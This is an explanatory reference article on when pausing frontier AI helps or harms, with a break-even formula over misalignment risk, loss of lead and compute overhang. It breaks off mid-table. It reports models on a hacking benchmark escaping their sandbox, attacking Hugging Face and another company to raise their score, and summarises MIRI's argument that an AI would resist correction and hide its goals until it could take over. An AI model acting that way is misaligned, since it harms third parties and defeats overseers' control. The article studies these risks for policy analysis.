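# When pausing frontier AI helps and when it harms: misalignment risk, loss of the lead and compute overhang

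## What a pause is, and the three estimates at issue

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to the work that makes the most advanced AI models more capable. It can last for a set time or until developers meet some condition, and safety research may continue. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States. Their Chinese rivals are some months behind. People who favour a pause think that future models could escape their developers' control, and that researchers need time to prevent this. Opponents answer that a less cautious company or an authoritarian state could use that time to take the lead. Another worry is that chip factories would keep running during a pause, so AI would advance faster than before once work resumed.

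Proposed pauses vary widely in length. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Nautilus recalls in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with conditions for lifting it instead of an end date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the letter has over 50,000 signatures. An October 2026 proposal from researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere would stop training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years.

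None of these would switch off the AI that people already have. As Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and the public could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as before.

### Who stops, and who carries on

In a one-sided pause, the leading company or country stops while its rivals carry on. The simplest case is a single company that halts for a month while its competitors keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. That pause would start out one-sided, in the hope that negotiation would change that.

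The leading companies of one country, such as the US, could also agree to stop together. They would no longer fear losing customers to each other, but Chinese developers would keep working, so the pause would still be one-sided between countries. The agreement could also violate competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US courts could treat even an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. An agreement to stop would presumably carry at least as much legal risk.

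A mutual pause binds both the leader and its main rivals. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a plan in which the United States and China halt frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale because it requires so much of world leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave current, safe applications alone.

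Pacing, unlike a pause, means deliberately advancing more slowly than is technically possible without halting completely. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. One method is a waiting period during which a company may not use a newly trained, much more capable model to help build the next one. Another is a ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model, which governments would raise only slowly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting danger thresholds in advance. Once AI research crossed one, companies would receive incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to wider use of existing AI.

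Any of the groups that might pause could pace instead:

| Who takes part | As a pause | As pacing |
|---|---|---|
| One company, while rivals carry on | It stops all capability work for a month | It waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research |
| The leading companies of one country | All US frontier companies stop; Chinese companies continue | All US frontier companies observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
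| The leader and its main rivals | The United States and China both halt for a couple of years | Both accept a slowly rising ceiling on computing power |

The categories in the table can overlap. If a regulator requires a company to prove safety before going further and the company cannot, pacing becomes a conditional pause. Other measures sound like a slowdown but barely slow capabilities. Delaying the public release of a finished model does not slow capability growth inside the company, which is why ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing. Postponing one training run also does little if the research around it continues. Anthropic recently postponed a run by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that, in his group's model, a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks that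 estimate is slightly too low.

### Misalignment, the lead and compute overhang

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI meant the models to work inside a closed environment. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models instead exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have the benchmark's solutions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into at least one other company. The models did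 this to get a better score, and nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI could contain that incident once its staff had noticed it. A misalignment catastrophe would be an irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI with unintended aims that its developers can no longer correct. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan describe how incidents like this one could lead to such a catastrophe. If AI takes over AI research, models may improve faster than companies can improve the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour.

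The lead is the number of months a rival takes to match a capability after the leader reaches it. If the best Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in May, the American lead is seven months. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months between US and Chinese models. The true gap may be wider, because Epoch counts from public release and US companies often keep their best models in-house for months first.

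If the United States paused with a seven-month lead, its followers might need more than seven months to draw level. The time they need is the catch-up time, and it may exceed the lead because followers draw on the leader's work. They train their models on the outputs of the leader's models (a practice known as distillation), read its papers, hire people who know its methods and sometimes steal its secrets. This flow is called diffusion, and it ends once the leader has nothing new to copy. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing down at home would also slow China down, and counts this as a benefit.

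How much losing the lead matters depends on who would take it. If a similar company in the same country does, little may change. In this context, Anthropic says it worries most about an outcome in which Chinese firms overtake American ones, authoritarian governments shape the norms for AI, and the best models make automated repression possible at scale.

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. Suppose a company doubles its computing power every year and each year trains one new model on all of it. It then pauses training for two years but keeps building data centres. When it resumes, it has four times the computing power it had at the start of the pause, and its next model can be one large jump instead of two smaller ones. Researchers lose the model in between, which they could have studied for warning signs.

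The size of the compute overhang depends on what the pause stops. The ten-year proposal of October 2026 would restrict the chips themselves. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by the people behind the proposal, explains that factories would switch to chips that can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. States would then phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. A pause that halts training but leaves chip production alone has no such protection against an overhang.

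### Why the estimates pull against each other

Judging a pause requires estimating three effects: how much it lowers the risk of misalignment, how likely it is to give someone else the lead, and how much faster AI would advance afterwards. All three tend to grow with the length of the pause. In a two-month pause, the leader loses little ground and few extra chips accumulate, but safety research may not achieve much. Several years might be long enough for that research to achieve a lot, but a rival could also catch up and data centres could multiply.

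Lifland thinks that only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He sees this as a reason to seek an international deal. Someone who thinks such a deal is impossible could accept both premises and conclude that a pause is pointless.

A mutual pause reduces the risk of falling behind rivals, so it can last longer. But a longer pause gives computing power more time to build up, unless the agreement also covers chips. A short one-sided pause allows less buildup but carries more risk of losing the lead, and that risk depends on timing. Rodriguez estimates that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. Once a competitor's AI can do all the work of AI research, a month's pause could put the company several months behind, because thousands of copies of that AI would be working around the clock.

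If AI will be enormously powerful, misalignment is more frightening, but it also matters more who gets there first, so believing this doesn't settle whether to pause either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants the second point, then argues that ordinary safety rules would barely affect the race. Those rules would delay AI development far less than a pause would, so that reassurance doesn't automatically extend to a pause.

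### How the question became practical in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people have signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

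The letter asks for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It doesn't call for a stop or a slowdown yet, and it sets no date, length or threshold of danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi credits its use of "pacing" rather than "pause", and its separation of preparing from acting, with allowing people who see the dangers very differently to sign. For example, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder. Senator Bernie Sanders soon blurred the distinction between preparing and acting when he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own scientists had called for "a pause button", and demanded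 that they pause now.

Meanwhile, laboratories had begun to pause some of their own work, briefly and unilaterally. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that in August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company said this came at a "real competitive cost" in an essay covered by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

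That OpenAI essay appeared on November 30, the same day as the second of Amodei's essays on pacing. OpenAI wants the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that neither proposes to stop development. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes pacing and can veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

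Much of the remaining disagreement is about magnitudes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic and the policy writer Dean Ball both say they signed the July letter. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at very roughly 40%, whereas Ball expects things to go extraordinarily well given "even moderate prudence". The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the danger is already so great that a lab should stop on its own, which would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi, who quotes all three, accepts that a lab should stop alone at some level of danger but doubts that the danger has reached that level. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports restraint in general but allows that new evidence about alignment could make the available options not worth taking.

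People who agree on the facts can still disagree about a pause because they give different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is without one, how much of that risk a pause would remove, how likely someone else is to take the lead and how much worse that would be, and how much danger the stored computing power would add afterwards.

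## A break-even formula for a pause

Combining these estimates in a single formula shows how they trade off. The formula below and the numbers in its baseline case are this reference's own illustration. The formula compares a particular pause with no pause and gives a break-even probability. If the pause is more likely than that to hand someone else the lead, it does more harm than good.

### A common scale for the outcomes

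To weigh a misalignment catastrophe against, say, a future in which China leads with safe AI, we need to value both on the same scale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. It assigns a value of 1 to a successful project and 0 to a disaster. If another team succeeds first, the losing team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

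The break-even formula uses this scale. A future in which the present leader builds advanced AI without a catastrophe counts as 1, and a catastrophe counts as 0. A future led by another actor with aligned AI counts as v, or 1 − e. The value of v depends on who is judging. An American official might put it well below 1 for a Chinese lead, while someone with no preference between the countries would set it at 1.

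A catastrophe counts as 0 no matter who causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the follower suffers the same penalty as the leader if the leader's AI turns out to be misaligned, because staying out of the race protects nobody. A rival's lead is therefore worth v only if the rival's AI is aligned.

Human extinction can have a value of zero and still count as far worse than losing the race, because only the relative values of the outcomes matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which a catastrophe can be as negative as one likes. A safe win is worth 1 to a country, and losing safely to a rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 preserves every comparison but raises v, the value of losing safely. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe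 win is good, v is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, v is 0.8. People who dread a catastrophe much more than losing the race should therefore choose a v close to 1.

### Building the formula

Let p be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe if the present leader builds advanced AI without a pause. Assume for now that the leader is certain to stay ahead if it doesn't pause. If p is 20%, there is an 80% chance of an outcome worth 1, and the expected value is 0.8. In general:

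Value without a pause = 1 − p

A pause gives safety researchers time, which removes some fraction r of the risk. If r is 0.25, a pause removes a quarter of the 20%, leaving 15%. Compute overhang then adds some probability of catastrophe, h. If h is 0.01, the risk goes back up to 16%. So if the leader pauses and still keeps its lead, the value is:

1 − p + rp − h

With these numbers that comes to 0.84, a little better than the 0.80 without a pause.

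But the leader may lose its lead. Let q be the extra probability, caused by the pause, that another actor takes the lead permanently, and let p′ be the probability that this actor causes a misalignment catastrophe. A future with that actor in the lead is then worth v(1 − p′). If v is 0.5 and p′ is 30%, it is worth 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

Finally, waiting has a cost of its own, c. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the people who would die during a delay and whom advanced AI might have saved. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligent AI could reduce. Both costs belong in c. The expected value of pausing is then:

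Value with a pause = (1 − q)(1 − p + rp − h) + q·v(1 − p′) − c

To find out what the pause gains, subtract the value without a pause, 1 − p, and collect the terms that contain q:

Gain from the pause = rp − h − c − q[(1 − p + rp − h) − v(1 − p′)]

The terms before q are what the pause achieves if the lead is perfectly safe. The square brackets contain the difference between keeping the lead after a pause and losing it, and multiplying that difference by q gives the expected loss from putting the lead at risk.

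The break-even probability, q*, is the value of q at which the gain is exactly zero:

q* = (rp − h − c) / [(1 − p + rp − h) − v(1 − p′)]

Suppose the top and bottom of this fraction are both positive, meaning the pause would help if the lead were safe and losing the lead would be harmful. Then the pause helps if q is below q* and does harm if q is above it.

### The baseline case

The baseline case sets r = 0.25, h = 0.01, v = 0.5, c = 0 and p′ = p + 0.1. The pause therefore removes a quarter of the misalignment risk, and overhang adds back one percentage point. A rival's success is worth half as much as the leader's, and the rival is ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. The delay itself does no harm, an assumption that favors the pause. These are round numbers chosen to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured any of them.

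The example above used the baseline values with p at 20%. In that case, pausing raises the expected value from 0.80 to 0.84 if the leader keeps its lead, but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.35 if the leader loses the lead. The possible loss of 0.45 is about eleven times the possible gain of 0.04, so pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below roughly one in twelve. The formula gives the same threshold, 0.04 / 0.49, or about 8%.

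Keeping everything else at its baseline value and changing only p gives very different answers:

| p | Gain if the lead is safe (rp − h) | Difference between keeping and losing the lead | Break-even probability q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.0025 | 0.53 | None: the pause harms anyway |
| 4% | 0 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.52 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.49 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.44 | 20% |
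| 50% | 0.115 | 0.42 | 28% |
| 75% | 0.1775 | 0.35 | 50% |

Informed people hold estimates across most of this range. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for the risk a country takes by racing, citing surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the baseline case, a p of 15% gives a q* of about 5%. Drake Thomas's estimate of very roughly 40% would give about 20%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adopts an AI Futures Project scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk. At that level, a pause would be worthwhile even if it had a nearly 50% chance of handing over the lead.

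Suppose two officials agree that a proposed pause has a 10% chance of giving China the lead, and agree on every other baseline number except p. The official who thinks p is 20% should oppose the pause, because 10% is more than 8%. The official who thinks p is 40% should support it. Their disagreement is about p, so arguing about China would not resolve it.

### When a pause harms even if the lead is safe

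If the risk that a pause removes, rp, is no larger than h + c, the pause has no net benefit to offset the danger of losing the lead. In the baseline case, this happens whenever p is 4% or lower. At 3%, for example, the pause removes 0.75 percentage points of risk but overhang adds 1 point, so the world is slightly worse off even if every rival also stops and nobody cheats.

Better verification can answer the objection that China would pull ahead during a pause, but only for people who think the probability of catastrophe, p, is substantial. For someone who puts p at 2%, even a perfectly verified agreement with China wouldn't make the pause a good idea on the baseline numbers.

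When p is just above 4%, small errors in the estimates can change the answer. At 5%, the pause removes 1.25 points of risk and overhang adds back one, leaving a net benefit of a quarter of a point. An error of a quarter of a point in either number could erase that benefit or double it. When p is 50%, the pause removes 12.5 points, so the same error in h hardly matters. People with low estimates of p therefore need to know much more about overhang before they can say whether a pause would help.

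### Why a higher p counts twice

With the baseline numbers filled in, the formula shrinks to:

q* = (0.25p − 0.01) / (0.54 − 0.25p)

A higher p makes the top of this fraction bigger and the bottom smaller, and both changes raise q*. The top grows because a pause that removes a quarter of the risk removes more when the risk is larger. The bottom shrinks because a lead is worth less when the leader is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A higher p also worsens the rival's prospects, but this reduces value by less because the rival's success counts for only half as much.

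Between p = 20% and p = 50%, the numerator nearly triples, from 0.04 to 0.115, while the denominator falls by only about 15%. Most of the increase in q* therefore comes from the extra risk that the pause removes. The familiar argument that there's no point in winning a race to a catastrophe is correct, but it accounts for the smaller part of the increase in the baseline case.

It also depends on the rival's success being worth much less than the leader's. If v were above 1 − r (0.75 here) and p′ rose in step with p, the denominator would grow with p. A higher p would still favour the pause by giving it more risk to remove, but it would no longer make the lead less valuable relative to the rival's.

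### When losing the lead costs nothing

Suppose the actor who takes over is just like the one that paused, so v = 1 and p′ = p. This might be roughly true of two American companies with similar safety practices. The bottom of the fraction is then rp − h. If c is zero, the top is also rp − h, and q* is 100%.

If the leader pauses and an identical rival overtakes it, the world faces the same risk as it would have without the pause. So a pause that would help if the leader kept its lead can't do net harm by putting that lead at risk. This would change a little if delay itself did harm, because the world would suffer that harm whether or not the leader stayed in front.

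If the rival would do as well as the leader does after its pause, with all the benefit of the extra safety research, then v(1 − p′) equals 1 − p + rp − h. The denominator is then zero and q drops out, so the decision depends only on whether rp is greater than h + c. If the rival would do even better than that, losing the lead counts in favour of pausing.

So anyone who argues against a pause because the leader will probably lose its position also needs to explain why the new leader would be worse.

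### Estimates for the same pause

The formula treats r, q and h as fixed numbers, but all of them grow with the length of the pause. Gan's model illustrates how quickly they might grow. A year of safety research at the normal pace reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a year's pause leaves companies with four times as much. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With those numbers, q would be small for a pause of two or three months and would rise sharply as the pause approached a year. Gan presents his inputs as a scenario rather than as measurements.

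Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* takes this reasoning to its limit. If China were two years behind when the West was about to create dangerous AI, the ideal pause would last 1.9999 years. The essay acknowledges that nobody may know how large the lead is or when the dangerous moment has come.

The values of r, q and h must therefore all describe the same pause. Someone who takes a large r from a proposal for a ten-year halt and a small q from a proposal for a one-month halt can easily conclude, mistakenly, that pausing is obviously right. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a short pause achieves almost nothing while assigning it the full risk of losing a long race.

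The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. In the baseline scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the same pause begins after about month 13, it does not lower that probability. An estimate of r is therefore of little use unless it specifies when the pause starts.

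The formula can also help decide whether to extend a pause. When p is 20%, the difference between keeping and losing the lead is about 0.49. If another month would add one percentage point to q, that month needs to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point, after subtracting any extra overhang and losses from delay. Bostrom expects researchers to solve the easier safety problems first, so each additional month would eventually add less safety. The post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* applies a similar test to a world without rivals, where waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

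### Estimates that move together

Using the average of each estimate in the formula can give the wrong answer, because the estimates are related. Suppose alignment seems equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, p is 10% and a pause removes 40% of the risk. If it's hard, p is 30% and a pause removes only 10% of the risk, because a little extra time isn't enough. The pause therefore removes 4 points of risk in the easy case and 3 in the hard one, for an average of 3.5. Multiplying the averages, which are p = 20% and r = 0.25 as in the example above, gives 5 points instead. Replacing 5 with 3.5 and leaving the other baseline values unchanged lowers q* from about 8% to about 5%.

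A high p could also come with a high r, if alignment problems are serious but researchers know how to make progress on them. The averages would then understate the benefit. A pause is also likely to affect the rival's risk. If the leader publishes what it learns about safety during the pause, the rival may use it, which would reduce p′. A rival country that no longer feels chased may also take more care.

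### A lead that might be lost anyway

So far the leader has been certain to stay in front unless it pauses. In reality a rival could overtake it anyway, through better research or by stealing its models. Let q₀ be the probability that this happens without a pause. The value without a pause becomes (1 − q₀)(1 − p) + q₀·v(1 − p′), and with a pause the chance of losing the lead becomes q₀ + q. Working through the same subtraction as before gives:

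Gain from the pause = (1 − q₀)(rp − h) − c − q[(1 − p + rp − h) − v(1 − p′)]

The benefit rp − h is multiplied by 1 − q₀, because making the leader's AI safer helps only if the leader builds it first. The loss from each extra point of q stays the same. If q₀ and p are both 20%, q* drops from about 8% to about 6.5%.

The term q measures only the extra chance of losing that the pause creates, and that extra chance does the same damage however likely the leader already was to lose. An insecure lead therefore does not by itself make a pause more attractive, though one might expect it to. It would do so only if it also left less room for the pause to increase the chance of losing, and q would then be smaller.

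### Outcomes the scale leaves out

The formula allows each actor only two outcomes, success or catastrophe. It leaves out cases where a leader builds aligned AI and then uses it to seize power, or causes a serious accident from which people recover and learn. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* makes a similar simplification, though its author acknowledges in a footnote that some good outcomes might be much better than others. Roussel and colleagues point out that models like these also overlook the possibility that the loser of a race may still go on to build its own AI. The leader's success therefore wouldn't necessarily end the danger unless the leader could also prevent a later catastrophe elsewhere.

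Taking expected values also ignores differences in attitudes to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how large a misalignment risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the economic growth that transformative AI might bring. In one case, a risk-averse planner would accept only about 0.0028%, while planners with low risk aversion would accept far more. The break-even formula has no separate term for risk aversion, so someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would have to move v closer to 1.

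The formula compares a full pause with no pause, but developers can also slow down without stopping. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete stop to an all-out race. The break-even formula can also be applied to a slowdown if r, q and h describe the slower pace. All three would probably be smaller than for a full pause of the same length, but not necessarily in proportion. A modest slowdown that brought half the safety benefit with only a tenth of the risk to the lead could be worth doing even where a full pause would be harmful.

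## The case for pausing even if it risks the lead

Some advocates of a pause would accept a sizeable risk of losing the lead because they think a catastrophe would be far worse. A supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, makes this case by comparing the expected value of two arrival dates for superintelligence. If it arrives by 2034, while researchers still barely understand how AI systems work inside, the supporter assumes a 50% chance of a good outcome and considers that generous. If the world waits until 2100 and spends the time on safety research, the assumed chance is 70%.

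The author then puts dollar values on the outcomes, with zero standing for a future in which AI never surpasses humans. A good outcome is worth 10²⁶ dollars, about what a trillion present-day Earths would produce in a year. A bad one costs 10¹⁸ dollars, for a trillion lost future lives at a million dollars each. The 66-year wait costs 10²⁴ dollars, because billions of people would meanwhile die of cancer, old age and other things that advanced AI might have prevented. The expected values are:

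Superintelligence by 2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ − 0.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

Superintelligence in 2100: 0.7 × (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) − 0.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

### Which numbers matter

Most of these huge numbers have almost no effect on the answer, because the loss from a bad outcome is only a hundred-millionth of the gain from a good one. The answer depends on the rise from 50% to 70% and the assumption that waiting reduces the value of a good outcome by only 1%. Under that assumption, safety research needs to raise the chance of success by only about half a percentage point to make up for the delay.

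The 1% is so low because the calculation counts everyone who might ever live. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would estimate a much larger loss from waiting, since most of today's adults will be dead by 2100. If waiting destroys more than about 29% of the value of a good outcome, building superintelligence in 2034 is the better choice. The author replies that 66 years hardly matter when the whole future is at stake. Better forecasts won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count. Someone who rejects a 66-year delay for this reason could still support a delay of a year or two.

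One reader objected that civilisation might collapse before 2100 without advanced AI. The author doubted that this would change the conclusion, and on these numbers it would do so only if the chance of a permanent collapse were above roughly 28%.

The 20-point improvement is harder to defend. The author addresses anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more, and suggests adding 20 points to whatever chance of success they start with. But someone who puts the risk at 5% starts with a 95% chance of success and can't add 20 points. If the pause instead removes two-fifths of the risk, as in the original example, that person gains two points, and the loss from the delay is about one. The pause is still better, but by one point instead of 19, and a slightly larger loss from the delay would reverse the result.

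The calculation also assumes that nobody builds superintelligence before 2100, which leaves no chance that a rival takes the lead. The break-even formula can account for that chance. The author's numbers correspond to p = 50%, r = 0.4, h = 0 and c = 0.007. With the baseline values for the rival (v = 0.5 and p′ = 60%), the pause is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below about 39%. That is a generous limit for a pause that most of the world observes. But if the United States stopped alone until 2100, it would almost certainly lose its lead, so the calculation can't justify a one-sided pause of that length.

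### If nobody can control superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think the risk is much higher. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

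Advocates of a pause start from the fact that developers don't write an AI's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as intended, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has learned. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served this purpose until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could learn a goal that matches the intended one at first but no longer does once the AI is much more capable.

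Such an AI would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach its goal if people changed the goal or switched it off. Tests might not reveal the problem, because an AI that cannot yet take over may behave well whatever its goals are. In that case, developers would learn its real goals only once it could take over, so they would have to make it safe on the first attempt.

None of these steps depends on who the developer is. MIRI likens superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb" that kills its maker along with everyone else, and expects the same result whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it.

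In the formula, this means that p and p′ are both close to 1. If both are 95% and the other values stay at baseline, going ahead without a pause is worth only 0.05, and letting China go first is worth 0.025. Losing the lead therefore reduces the value by 0.025, while a pause that removes a quarter of the risk adds almost 0.23 after accounting for overhang. The break-even probability of losing the lead is 90%. Even for someone who considers a future under Chinese leadership worthless, it is 82%.

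The main objection is that nobody has shown p to be anywhere near 95%. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and names three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares have an 80% chance of being right on each question, and need to be right on all three, p is about 51%. The baseline break-even probability is then a little under 30%.

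Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, reply that governments shouldn't need certainty. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against far smaller accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. This is a good reason to seek a halt that everyone observes, but not to stop alone, because a p of 10% gives a break-even probability of only 3% in the baseline case. The decision to stop alone depends heavily on whether the risk is 10% or 90%. Experts disagree about that, and even one expert's estimates can vary. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggesting 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments, and elsewhere putting the existential threat above 50%.

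### Why MIRI wants a mutual halt

Even people with such a high p have little reason to want the United States to pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, companies in other countries might catch up within a couple of years. MIRI thinks aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers, so six months would achieve very little. If those six months removed 1% of a 95% risk, the benefit would be just under one percentage point, and the baseline overhang would cancel it.

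Critics often miss that supporters are asking for a mutual pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) parodies this with a supporter who proposes an agreement with China and an opponent who answers that America can't pause unilaterally.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition with three sets of controls:

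- **Training.** Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor and approve runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers could not train another like it.
- **Chips.** Governments would track down existing AI chips as well as new ones. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
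- **Research.** Members would ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI. Such methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year. After four more years at that rate, a run at the legal limit could match one that needs 80 times as much computing today.

Neither country would have to trust the other, because each would check compliance using its own intelligence services alongside inspectors, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities involved.

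Supporters of a pause would also start it before AI becomes clearly dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would then have to control how people run the model, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

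China might not sign. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticises *A Narrow Path*, a comparable proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, for making unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. MIRI accepts that governments lack the will to sign today, but argues that a near miss or public pressure could change this quickly. It suggests smaller steps first, such as direct lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. This makes an agreement conceivable, but doesn't show how likely one is.

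A member could also break the agreement and race to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips in existence makes this easier. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to react. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and because governments are more likely to accept that. Under a mutual halt, q would therefore be much smaller than under a one-sided pause of the same length, but not zero. The drafters list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

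Others fear that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that a global halt carries a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, but a medium risk of locking in a bad regime. They judge that an American government project to win the race carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lock-in. Scher and colleagues add that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, an outcome that the break-even formula leaves out.

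### The argument against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against a race but do not assume that catastrophe is almost certain. By AGI they mean AI that at least matches the most capable humans in every cognitive field. A country races if its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI first. It could stop racing and still develop AI, so their argument supports pacing as much as a full pause.

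They use a table of payoffs to describe the choice facing two countries, and then revise the numbers. Only the ranking of the numbers is meant to matter.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs after the revisions |
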